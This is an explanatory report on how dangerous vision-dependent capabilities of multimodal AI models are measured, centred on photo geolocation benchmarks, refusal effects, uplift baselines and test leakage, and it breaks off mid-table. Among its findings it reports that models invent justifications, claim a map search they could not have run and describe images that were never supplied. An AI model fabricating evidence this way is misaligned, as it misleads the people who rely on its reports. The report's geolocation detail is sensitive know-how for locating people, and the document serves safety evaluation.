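# Dangerous capabilities that depend on vision in multimodal AI models, and how they are tested

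## What makes a capability depend on vision, and how it is measured

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images (and often video frames) along with text, and answers in text. Most widely used chatbots now run on such models. People use them to ask about photos of menus and error messages, and blind users use them to get descriptions of their surroundings. Some uses can hurt people. For example, a stalker can upload a holiday snapshot and ask where it was taken. How worrying that is depends on how much the picture contributes to the answer and whether the model does better than the tools the stalker already had.

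A capability is vision-dependent if performance drops substantially when a tester removes the image or replaces it with a short text description. Many abilities that look visual do not meet this condition. For example, a model that explains a doorbell's wiring diagram may be repeating what it learned from text about doorbells.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a short word, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Pictures must be converted to the same form. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical arrangement. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A small connecting network then compresses every two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token, a list of the same length as those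 for text tokens. The language model processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer. For video, the developers put a text time stamp before each group of frames.

The number of patches limits how much detail the model receives. OpenAI describes the limits for its GPT-6 Astra model in its developer documentation. The system covers an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image 1,024 pixels square needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. At the "high" detail setting, the limit is 2,500 patches. An image 2,048 pixels square would need 4,096, so the system shrinks it to 1,600 by 1,600 pixels. At the "low" setting, the image must fit within 512 by 512 pixels. A shop sign 40 pixels wide in the 2,048-pixel image is then 31 pixels wide at "high" and 10 at "low", and at 10 pixels it is too small to read. A safety test at low detail can therefore understate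 what the same model can do at full resolution. According to the documentation, the model also does not process file names or metadata, so it cannot use GPS coordinates stored in a photo file.

Models acquire world knowledge through training. The Qwen team first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion more. The training data included landmarks, plants, food and vehicles, as well as images containing text in dozens of languages. A model that can identify a make of car, a species of tree and the language on a road sign has most of what it needs to guess a country, even if no one intended to build a location tool.

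A model must still connect what it sees to what it knows. To say which country a glacier in a photo is in, for example, it must first recognise the Perito Moreno glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on the recall step, using only photos whose subject the model had named correctly. It compared each model's answers with those of a language model given the name in writing. Eleven of the 14 did worse from the photo. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small early model, scored 19% from photos and 30% from text, while GPT-4o scored 73% and 77%. In the weak models, the object's identity emerged only after the early layers that look up facts. Reasoning in writing before answering closed much of the gap, and GPT-4o then scored 79% from both photos and text.

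A model's design also matters. Many of the weakest models in that comparison combined a finished language model with a separately trained encoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training on images and text together from the start. The shift is incomplete. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports that the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained its vision encoder from scratch, but the Youtu-VL 2.0 model still starts from a ready-made one.

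### Evidence, document, feedback

The hazards differ in what the image provides. When someone asks a model to work out where a street is or identify a face, the image provides evidence that nobody has put into words. The person asking may not know which details matter, such as the shape of a bollard or the colour of a kerb.

Circuit diagrams and floor plans are drawn to convey information, and a parts list or written description can often convey much of it. If the user can type that out, a text-only model may do nearly as well as one that sees the image.

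In laboratory work, the image often shows the result of what the user just did, and the next piece of advice depends on that result. The same is true of a frame from a camera on a moving device. A beginner who cannot tell a good result from a bad one cannot describe it in text either, so a model that sees the picture may supply the skill the beginner lacks. A proper test would run over several rounds, since reading one picture correctly is weak evidence that the model's advice will get the user to a working result.

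### Image ablation

Image ablation means running the same test with and without the image to measure what the image contributes. Running the test again with a caption in place of the image makes the result easier to interpret. The example below uses invented scores for a test of 200 questions about photographs, each with four answer options.

| What the model receives (invented example) | Correct answers |
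|---|---|
| Question and image | 80% |
| Question and caption | 60% |
| Question alone | 45% |
| (Random choice among four options) | 25% |

The image contributes 80 − 45 = 35 points. A caption supplies 15 of those, and the other 20 come from details that the caption left out. The 20 points between random choice and the question alone come from the wording of the questions and background knowledge. If the caption run had scored 78%, anyone able to describe the picture would gain little from the model's vision.

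Results depend heavily on who writes the caption, because an expert who knows the question will mention the telling detail and so give away part of the answer. *MemEye* (2026) therefore compares generic captions with captions written for the task, keeping the question text the same. Generic captions can lose a lot of the image's information. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer 33,027 questions from captions alone. Models with nearly identical scores on ordinary image questions fell by up to 32% when measured by how useful their captions were.

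Real tests often depend on the image less than their designers assumed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six well-known image and video tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original scores. That ratio somewhat overstates how well they did without images, because it includes lucky guesses, and random guessing scores 50% on a yes/no test. But guessing does not account for the whole result. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% (456 of 1,042 questions) without them. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model kept more than half of its above-chance score without the images.

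According to *MMGist* (2026), a model can answer a question about an image without seeing it mainly when the wording or the options leave only one plausible choice, or when the question asks for a fact the model already knows. Five models that received only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a standard test on science diagrams. *KMMMU* (2026) describes another way that matters for technical drawings, in which a model reconstructs a textbook diagram from its usual layout without reading the one supplied.

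Other question sets depend heavily on the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on questions about 540 images. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-6-Luna, a recent model, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. The size of the drop depends on the questions as much as on the model, so a drop measured on one test can't be assumed to hold on another.

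How the tester removes the image also changes the result. GPT-5.1 mostly scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they silently dropped the image. A tester who gives that warning will underestimate the text-only score and overestimate how much the image contributes. The model's explanation is not reliable evidence that it used the image either. With no image attached, the leading models confidently described one more than 60% of the time, in some cases including details as specific as a licence plate.

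Removing the image is a nearly useless test for photo location. The question "Where was this taken?" contains no clues to the location, so every model will score close to zero without the image. Replacing the photo with a caption, or blurring the shop signs in it, distinguishes the models better because it shows whether they read text or recognise places.

### Capability, refusal and uplift

A capability test measures what a model can do when it attempts a task, while a refusal test measures whether it declines a harmful request. A refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do. The two are easy to confuse in a results table, because a refused question and a wrong answer both score zero.

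OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), an early list of these hazards, reports that OpenAI steered the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The 0% accuracy is a result of refusal training, so it does not show whether the model could match a face to a name.

Partial refusal is harder to spot. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models. Averaged over four sets of photos, OpenAI's o3 named the right city more often than any other model, but on photos resembling social media posts it placed only 37% within a kilometre, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It also failed to give usable coordinates 33.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% for GPT-4.1. For o4-mini the failure rate was 61.4%, largely because it answered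 with phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The published rate combines such refusals with answers that simply lacked numbers, so it can't be used to calculate the models' underlying ability.

Excluding refused photos from the score can still misstate a model's capability. Suppose (again with invented numbers) a model declines 40 of 100 photos and places 36 of the other 60 within a kilometre. It scores 36% on all the photos and 60% on those it answered. Neither figure shows how well it could place all 100, because the photos it declined may have been easier or harder than the rest. Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation*, a chart of how well models find people's homes from their posts, is at least explicit about counting a user the model declined to place as a miss at every distance.

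A better remedy is to test the model with its safeguards off as well as on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and ask developers to state how many questions the model refused. For open-weight models, the run without safeguards is the relevant one, because users can remove refusals. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that the open-weight models it tested on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks performed worse than its own best models but were often still capable enough to cause concern.

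Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. Measuring it takes people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call for at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. They define the uplift ratio as

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

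A ratio of 1 means the model did not help. If people without the model never succeed, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. The raw scores should be reported with the ratio, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 18% to 90% both give U = 5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

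### Four baselines

Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on what it is compared with. The figures below are invented results for a test on 100 street photos.

| Who or what places the photos (invented example) | Within 1 km |
|---|---|
| Untrained person, no tools | 5 |
| Expert, no tools | 25 |
| Specialist tool alone | 30 |
| Person using the specialist tool | 45 |
| Model alone | 40 |
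| Person using the model | 50 |

The same model has an uplift ratio of 50/5 = 10 compared with an untrained person with no tools, but 50/45, or about 1.1, compared with a person who already uses the specialist tool.

Comparing a model with untrained people shows whether it offers a skill that most people lack. Beating them is weak evidence of danger, because a free search tool might beat them too. For a fair comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for giving people and models the same tasks, instructions and access to tools, and for testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

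An expert baseline shows how skilled the model is. If a model matches experts, a rare skill becomes available to anyone with an account. Because "expert" can mean different things, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how many experts took part, what qualified them and how they were recruited. Even a model that outperforms experts may add no danger if other software has long done the same. For example, knowing that a model compares faces as well as a trained examiner tells us little until we also compare it with face-matching systems, for which testers publish error rates.

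Comparing general models with a specialist tool shows whether they can do more than existing technology. In GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, from a network of investigative journalists, the outlet Bellingcat used Google Lens, an image search tool, as the specialist tool. This comparison doesn't account for access. A specialist system may be expensive, open only to the police, or ineffective outside the regions its reference data cover, so a general model that performs worse could still be the best tool available to an ordinary stalker.

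A person using the specialist tool is the baseline closest to what was possible before the model existed, and the only one that supports a claim of uplift. People crop the picture, discard implausible matches and check candidates on a map, which the tool does not do on its own. This baseline is also the most expensive to collect, and its results vary with how much time and practice the participants get.

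### Measuring how far off a guess is

Photo location has an advantage over most dangerous capabilities in that the error is a number of kilometres. Testers compute the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true place, with the haversine formula:

$$d = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\phi}{2} + \cos\phi\,\cos\hat\phi\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

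Here *r* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and φ and φ̂ are the true and guessed latitudes. Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, with all angles in radians. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so a model that rounds its coordinates to one decimal place can miss by more than 5 km even when it has recognised the building.

Two common summaries of these distances are the median error, which is the distance that half of the guesses fall within, and the percentage of photos for which the guess is within *N* kilometres of the true location. Grainge and colleagues set *N* to 1, 25, 200 and 750, for street, city, region and country. The two summaries can give very different results, as the following example of two invented models with five photos each shows.

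| | Errors in km (invented) | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.6, 40, 300, 2,000 | 40 km | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 15, 25, 40, 60, 90 | 40 km | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The models tie on the median and within 25 km, and B does better within 200 km, but only A ever identifies the right street. For stalking, the 1 km column matters most, and a developer who published only the median would hide the difference. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, a test on 6,000 photos, reports both measures. Its size also makes the results more precise. A share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points with 6,000 photos, compared with about 10 points with 100.

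Refusals also distort the median. If model A declined its two worst photos, its median error would fall from 40 km to 0.6 km if the tester left them out, but stay at 40 km if the tester counted them as infinitely far off.

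## Anthropic's test on 6,000 photos, and the comparison with expert players

Chatbots first drew wide attention for working out where photos were taken in April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model and users began posting examples with their holiday snapshots. Some tried it on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a place in Google Street View and mark its location on a world map. Sam Patterson, a player in the Master Division, one step below the top, reported that o3 beat him over five rounds, though that is too few to settle much. Newer models did not always do better. Later in 2025, GIJN reported that GPT-5 Pro placed five of Bellingcat's hardest photos no more accurately than the older o4-mini-high.

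### The photos and the scores

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports a far larger test of photo location, and also covers account linking and drone software. Anthropic is concerned that the cost of an analyst's time, more than secrecy, has kept many people hard to find, and that a model that does the same work cheaply takes away some of that protection.

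The photos came from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million photos and videos from Flickr. Anthropic used only photos with a permissive licence and a precise location tag, removed those that nobody could place (such as vector art and extreme close-ups), and balanced the rest by continent. Each model received the photos without location tags or other metadata, and had no reverse image search or other tools.

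The collection has been public for years, so a model might have seen some of these photos and their tags in training. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on photos newer than the models' training data and found a similar distribution of results. This makes it unlikely that the models scored as they did because they had memorized individual photos.

The table gives the results for four of Anthropic's Claude models and for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.

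| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic attributes the jump from Opus to the Mythos models to better vision and better knowledge of the world. One photo of a pub called the Stags Head shows how the two combine. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could all read the name, and Mythos 5 used other clues in the picture to place the pub correctly in Cape Town. The name led Opus and Sonnet to a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, while Opus, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

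### What 37 km means for someone in hiding

Half of Mythos Preview's guesses fell within 37 km of the true place. A circle of that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, nearly three times the area of Greater London. Such a guess would not reveal the address of someone who has fled a violent partner, but it could reveal their city or region, which may be bad enough if the partner also knows where they are likely to work. A guess within 1 km leaves about three square kilometres, which a determined person can search on foot or by scrolling through Street View. Mythos Preview got that close on roughly 1,420 of the 6,000 photos.

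The risk grows with the number of photos. If each guess had an independent 23.7% chance of landing within a kilometre, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 1 − 0.763⁵, or about 74%. The real figure could be much lower because photos from one person often show the same surroundings, so the chances are not independent. The searcher must also work out which guess is right, though several guesses in the same neighbourhood would be a strong hint.

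Ranking the models by median error hides some of this risk. Kimi K3 makes more large mistakes than Opus 5, and its median error is more than twice as high. But it finds the right neighbourhood nearly as often, placing 16.7% of photos within 1 km compared with 18.0% for Opus 5, a difference about the size of the sampling error. Users can also run Kimi K3 without Moonshot's safeguards.

Bellingcat tested Anthropic's results on 52 photos that had never been online, asking each model for a single set of coordinates per photo (Postma and Ramalho, 2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*). Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 photos (19%) within a kilometre, and the top ones placed more than half within 25 km. With so few photos, the 19% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it is consistent with Anthropic's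 figures but doesn't closely confirm them. Postma and Ramalho conclude that no model came close to reliably finding the exact spot, and that investigators still need people to check the answers.

### How good are the players?

Anthropic had no human scores for its own photos, so it used human scores from another study. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialist location system that played 458 GeoGuessr duels against people who did not know they were playing a machine. According to Anthropic, the human players' median errors in those duels were 151 km in the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Both Mythos models have a lower median error than the Champion Division players, and Opus 5 has roughly the same median error as the Master Division players. Anthropic concludes that leading models are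 "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos".

No player has attempted Anthropic's 6,000 photos, however, and the duels are not directly comparable because GeoGuessr makes each round harder than the one before. The PIGEON system had a median error of 44 km on 5,000 Street View locations outside its training data. Its error was larger in the duels, which Haas and colleagues attribute to the rising difficulty. The players' error of 151 km therefore comes from unusually hard places, and they would probably do better on ordinary ones.

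Flickr photos cluster at places that many people photograph. In four standard sets of Flickr photos that Haas and colleagues used, between 58% and 77% of the photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in their training data, compared with 8% for a set of Street View images. Anthropic's check on newer photos rules out memory of a particular picture, but a model may still have learned to recognise the square or waterfall in it from thousands of others. This is a real ability that a stalker could use, though it helps less with a photo of an ordinary residential street. Many of the Flickr photos also show scenes away from any road, where a player's knowledge of road markings and bollards would help little.

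Other differences favoured the players. They could turn around and move along the road, while each model received one still frame. When Haas and colleagues gave an early version of their system four images covering all 360 degrees instead of a single image, its median error fell from 131 km to 61 km. But the players had little time. Once one player guesses, the opponent may have only 15 seconds left, whereas someone trying to find a person from a photo can study it for hours.

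Some of these differences favor the models and others favor the players, and nobody has measured their combined effect. The best models place varied photos with a smaller typical error than champions achieve in fast, difficult duels, but a champion might still match or beat them on the same photos. Anthropic treats the players only as a proxy.

### Models and finalists on the same rounds

A newer study comes closer to a fair match. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, took 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups and gave them to 23 models in an offline copy of Street View. The models could rotate, zoom and move, and had up to 40 steps before they had to answer. They had no web access. The score for a guess *d* kilometres from the true place was

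$$S(d) = 5000\,e^{-10d/D}$$

where *D* is 14,917 km, a measure of the size of the world map. A guess 1 km off scores 4,997 and one 25 km off scores 4,917, so the game hardly distinguishes the right street from the right city.

The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352, equivalent to 207 km. The models' relative performance was about the same on 80 locations that Mao and colleagues chose, so there is no sign that broadcasts of the finals leaked into their training data and raised their scores.

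About half of Opus 4.8's shortfall comes from two rounds in which it ran out of steps before answering and scored zero. It averaged 4,570 on the other 40 rounds. When Mao and colleagues let it turn and zoom but not move, its score rose to 4,646, within 124 points of the finalists. Most other models improved too, largely because walking around had used up their steps.

Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case of the same problem. On the rounds it answered, it averaged 4,937, equivalent to an error of about 19 km and better than the finalists' overall average. But it scored zero on 18 of the 42 rounds, mostly because it ran out of steps. As with refusals, an average that leaves out those rounds can't be compared with the finalists' score. It does suggest that a user who simply asked for a best guess would get more accurate answers than the model's overall average of 2,821 implies.

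The comparison with the finalists is still uneven. They had one minute per round and placed their guesses on a map, while the models had more time but had to write coordinates from memory. Taking the better of two guesses also sets a higher bar than a single expert would. Neither Mythos model took part. For Street View, the strongest models in this test can fairly be described as "approaching" the best humans, but not yet as "superhuman". Even models that could move to a street sign had trouble with exact places. In a separate set of questions, the five best models named the right country 82–89% of the time but the right street 27–45% of the time, though there were only 11 street questions.

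Testing the same models on Street View images and ordinary photos would show how far their skill on Street View carries over. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* tracks a test that includes both, with four maps of Street View images made for GeoGuessr and one map of user-uploaded photos. But the test typically uses about 100 images per map, and as few as 20 for expensive models. With 20 images, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points, which is too wide to tell the leading models apart.

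Radu Casapu, a Georgia Tech student, won the GeoGuessr World Championship in 2025. He told Georgia Tech (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models, and that before long there might be none. The models' consistency worried him as a competitor, since even the best humans make mistakes.

### Right answers, poor explanations

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), presented at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also drew on Casapu and two Champion Division players to test whether models can explain their guesses. The three experts wrote 800 explanations for 500 GeoGuessr scenes, listing the clues in each picture and what each clue suggested. In one explanation, the expert took the poles and road lines as signs of Argentina, then used the vegetation and a distant ridge to narrow the location to the Córdoba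 mountains.

The models came close to the experts at naming the right country. The experts were right for 90%, 97% and 97% of their scenes, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for GPT-5. Naming the country is a much coarser measure than distance, since a guess in the wrong half of Brazil still counts as correct.

Talreja and colleagues used a language model to grade the explanations. It measured precision, which is how well the expert's explanation supported each statement in the tested model's explanation, and recall, which is how much of the expert's explanation the tested model covered. The two combine into an F1 score out of 100. Experts graded against one another averaged only 56.7, because they pick different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7, and GPT-5 scored 42.3.

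GPT-4.1 named the right country only 78% of the time, well behind GPT-5 and the Gemini models, but it scored highest for its explanations. This shows that finding a place and explaining how it was found are partly separate skills.

In the most telling comparison, Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the names of the country and city and had it invent an explanation without seeing the image. It scored 18.1. Two small open-weight models that did see the image, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3-VL, scored only 24.0 and 22.4, even though they named the right country 58% and 64% of the time. Their guesses clearly drew on the image, but their explanations contained little that someone couldn't have written from the place name alone.

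Larger models made similar errors. In a photo from Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post as the standard German design. In another answer, it wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location, although it had no access to tools. Models also tended to miss small details that experts relied on, such as snow poles far down a road. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he believes the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support the guess, some of it true and some made up.

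The real gap may be somewhat smaller than the gap in scores. A model that cites true but different clues loses points, and the experts sometimes used a compass that the models did not have. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human grading (0.69). All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A stalker needs only the location, so a poor explanation doesn't hinder them. It matters more to an investigator who has to defend a finding, and to anyone who asks a model which details to crop out before posting a photo. If some of the clues the model lists are made up, that person may crop out a harmless tree and miss the signpost that reveals the location.

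### Finding people from their words

Anthropic also tested whether models could find people without images. It used GeoText, a 2010 collection of location-tagged tweets from users in the United States. Anthropic treated the centre of the small area where a user tweeted most often as the user's home, and kept the 1,697 test users whose home it could identify this way. The models received a week of each user's posts, with codes in place of account names, and could use a search tool. A monitor blocked any search that contained a user's code or repeated a run of words from a post.

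To check whether the models had memorised the collection, Anthropic gave them only the codes of 185 users, without the posts. The models' median errors were 800–2,000 km. Always guessing New York City would have given 677 km for the same users, so the models had evidently not learned where the users lived.

With the posts, Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did almost as well, at 20.9 and 21.7 km, while Kimi K3 (26.4 km) and Sonnet 5 (31.3 km) were further off. Always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km, which is fairly low because so many of the users lived there.

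The 20 km error from text and the 37 km error from photos are not directly comparable because the tests set different tasks. The text test covered one country and gave the models a week of evidence and a search tool. The photo test covered every inhabited continent and gave them a single photo and no tools. Guessing the same place every time would have missed most of those photos by thousands of kilometres. The models also had to work out where a person lived in the text test, but where the camera stood in the photo test.

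Within 1 km, the order reverses. At least one of the six models in the text test reliably placed each of 135 users (8%) that closely, while Mythos Preview alone did so for 23.7% of photos. Anthropic found that 95 of the 135 users had revealed their location by naming things like a dormitory, a venue or a street. Another 17 gave subtler clues, such as slang, local radio stations, transit lines and sports teams. The remaining 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

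More elaborate research did not always help. When one user mentioned a grandmother's surname in a memorial post, both Mythos models searched for family records. They identified the family's metropolitan area correctly, but their estimates were 87–95 km from the user's home. Anthropic had restricted the models' searches, and it suspects that they would locate users more accurately with fewer restrictions and several rounds of searching.

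Finding the right metropolitan area therefore does not require vision, at least for people who post often about their daily lives. The models also differed much less on text than on photos. Sonnet 5's median error was about one and a half times Mythos Preview's on the posts, but ten times on the photos. Better vision and knowledge of what places look like seem to matter most when the person has written nothing useful, and a photo can narrow the search to a neighbourhood without naming it.

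Neither test measures what a photo adds to a person's written posts. To measure that, a tester would need users who post both text and photos, and would have to run the models on the text alone, the photos alone, and the two together.

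## General models against specialist location tools

Anthropic compared its models with one another, with Kimi K3 and with GeoGuessr players. A stalker can also use software built to locate photos. Researchers have been developing such software since 2008, long before chatbots accepted images. If it works as well as a chatbot, general models mainly make an existing ability easier to use. The best specialist systems still beat leading general models on the usual tests in 2026, but a study from November of that year attributed much of their lead to a flaw in the tests.

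### How specialist systems work

Specialist systems depend on reference data, the located photos that they train on or search through. The simplest design is retrieval. A neural network turns every reference photo into a list of numbers, does the same with the new photo, and the system looks for the most similar list:

$$\text{best match} = \arg\max_i \frac{q \cdot r_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert r_i \rVert}$$

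Here *q* is the list for the new photo and *r*ᵢ is the list for reference photo *i*. The system copies the coordinates of the best match, so it can only name places in its reference data and may confuse similar-looking streets on different continents. GeoCLIP, a 2023 system, learns from photos with known locations which coordinates go with which scenes. It then compares the new photo with a list of 100,000 coordinates instead of with reference photos.

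*Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage to deal with look-alike places. The system fetches up to 12 candidate locations, and another network scores each one using street-view images from the surrounding area. On YFCC4k, a standard set of about 4,500 Flickr photos, the second stage raised the share of photos placed within 1 km of their true location from 9.1% to 33.0%.

Classification systems divide the globe into cells and train a network to pick the right one. Every photo in a cell gets the same coordinates, so the size of the cells limits the accuracy. OpenStreetView-5M (OSV-5M), a set of about five million street-view images, comes with a grid of 11,399 cells. If these were spread evenly over the world's land, each would cover about 13,000 square kilometres, and a guess in the right cell could still be tens of kilometres off. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and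 colleagues, 2025) lists this coarseness as the main weakness of classification, and the need for dense reference photos as the main weakness of retrieval. General models have a similar weakness, as the ten tested in the paper did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data.

PLONK, a generative system, learns a probability distribution over the Earth's surface for each photo. It starts from a random point and moves it in small steps towards places that fit the picture. Repeating this gives many points, which might form one tight cluster for a famous bridge and several clusters on different coasts for an ordinary beach.

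Other systems combine retrieval with a language model. G3 finds the reference photos most and least similar to the photo being located and puts their coordinates into prompts for a vision-language model, which proposes locations. A separate network then picks the proposal that best fits the photo. GeoRanker takes the reference photos that G3 retrieved, adds a few locations proposed by a vision-language model, and uses a second model to rank all the candidates by how close they are likely to be to where the photo was taken.

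### The same photographers in the test and the reference data

One person's photos tend to share a camera, a style and a home region. If someone has photos in both the test and the reference data, a system can match them by camera or style and estimate roughly the right location without recognising anything in the scene. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this could happen in five standard test sets, counting each uploading account as one photographer.

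| Test set | Images | Photographers | Images whose photographer is also in the reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-5M | 210,122 | 5,318 | 98.2% |
| YFCC4k | 4,536 | 3,481 | 75.3% |
| YFCC26k | 25,600 | 13,018 | 70.2% |
| MP16-Reason-Test | 12,000 | 9,786 | 56.0% |
| Im2GPS3k | 2,997 | 198 | 0% |

OSV-5M keeps every test image at least 1 km from every training image and never splits a continuous series of images between the two sets. Chuzhoy and colleagues regard the 1 km gap as enough to prevent memorisation, and report that Pinpoint names the right country for 84.8% of the test images. But even among test images at least 100 km from any training image, 86.9% came from a photographer who also had images in the training set. Jiang and colleagues did not test Pinpoint, so nobody knows how much of its 84.8% accuracy depends on this overlap.

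To measure the effect on other systems, Jiang and colleagues split OSV-5M again, putting all of each photographer's images in either the training set or the test set. They kept the 1 km gap between the sets and closely matched the original mix of countries. The new training set has 4.02 million images, 18% fewer than the original.

Because a smaller training set could by itself lower accuracy, Jiang and colleagues also built a control training set of the same size, drawn at random from the original without regard to photographer. If a system does well with the control and badly with the separated set, the difference must come from the photographers. They retrained PLONK and a classifier on each set, and had the retrieval systems search each set in turn. The general models worked zero-shot, without training on or looking up examples prepared for the task.

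### Street-view images

The table shows how often each system named the right country on the same 5,000 OSV-5M test images. It leaves out five lower-scoring systems.

| System | Design | Standard reference data | Control | Photographers separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | Generative | 73.6% | 73.7% | 46.9% |
| GeoRanker | Retrieval and language model | 70.8% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | Retrieval | 70.7% | 70.4% | 42.4% |
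| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General model | 66.4% | – | 66.4% |
| QuadTree | Classification | 60.4% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General model | 57.9% | – | 57.9% |

PLONK's score fell 26.7 percentage points, taking it from first place to fourth, while Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol moved up to first and second with unchanged scores. PLONK had led Gemini by 7.2 points and now trailed it by 19.5 (95% confidence interval 16.3 to 22.9). The control lowered no specialist's score in the table by more than 1.6 points, so the size of the training set explains very little.

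Separating photographers can also leave whole regions without reference data, which would hurt any specialist. Jiang and colleagues checked for this effect on a larger set of about 127,000 test images. Three quarters of those images lie in cells that still contain training images, and PLONK still lost 24.8 points on these relative to the control. Accuracy did not fall for test images whose photographers remained in the training set.

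When a test image's photographer was in the database, the retrieval system's best match was another image by the same person 57.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% for a random choice among images at a similar distance. Jiang and colleagues then replaced each of these matches with the best one by a different photographer, and country accuracy on the affected images fell from 93.1% to 48.3%. The database still covered most of these locations, with another photographer's image within 50 km for 71% of them, but the new best match was that close only 2.9% of the time.

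Similar-looking scenes do not fully explain the preference for images by the same photographer. Jiang and colleagues also compared pairs of candidate images that were equally far from the test location and that an independent network scored as equally similar to the test image. The retrieval system still ranked the image by the test image's photographer higher in about 56% of these pairs.

The general models also had an unfair advantage, because 274 of the 5,000 street-view images have GPS coordinates printed on them, which a vision-language model can read. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, placed 4.4% of the images within 1 km but only 4.9% within 25 km, which would make sense if it read most of those locations from the printed coordinates. The general models' scores within 1 km on this test are therefore weak evidence of their ability to recognise places.

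The printed coordinates can't explain the reversal, though. Even if Gemini got all 274 of these images right, it still named the correct country for 64.5% of the others. GeoRanker, the best specialist once photographers were separated, could have got at most 50.6% of those right. Under the same assumption, GPT-6.1-Sol also stays ahead of GeoRanker, with 55.5%.

Some general models did worse than the specialists. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right country for 38.3% of the images and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B for 34.9%, both behind PLONK, GeoRanker and plain retrieval even after the separation. But Gemini-3.8-Flash is not Google's strongest model, so the best general models may beat the specialists by more than they did in this test.

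### Flickr photos

Flickr photos are closer to what people post about their lives, and for these Jiang and colleagues measured the share located to within 1 km. GeoRanker, G3 and plain retrieval normally look up YFCC4k photos in a database of 4.1 million other Flickr photos. Jiang and colleagues removed from that database all 283,095 photos by photographers whose work appears in YFCC4k.

The original database contained exact copies of 467 test photos, 10.3% of the test set. To build the control for this test, Jiang and colleagues first deleted these copies, then removed random photos until the control was the same size as the database without the test photographers' photos.

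| System | Original database | Control: copies and random photos removed | Test photographers removed |
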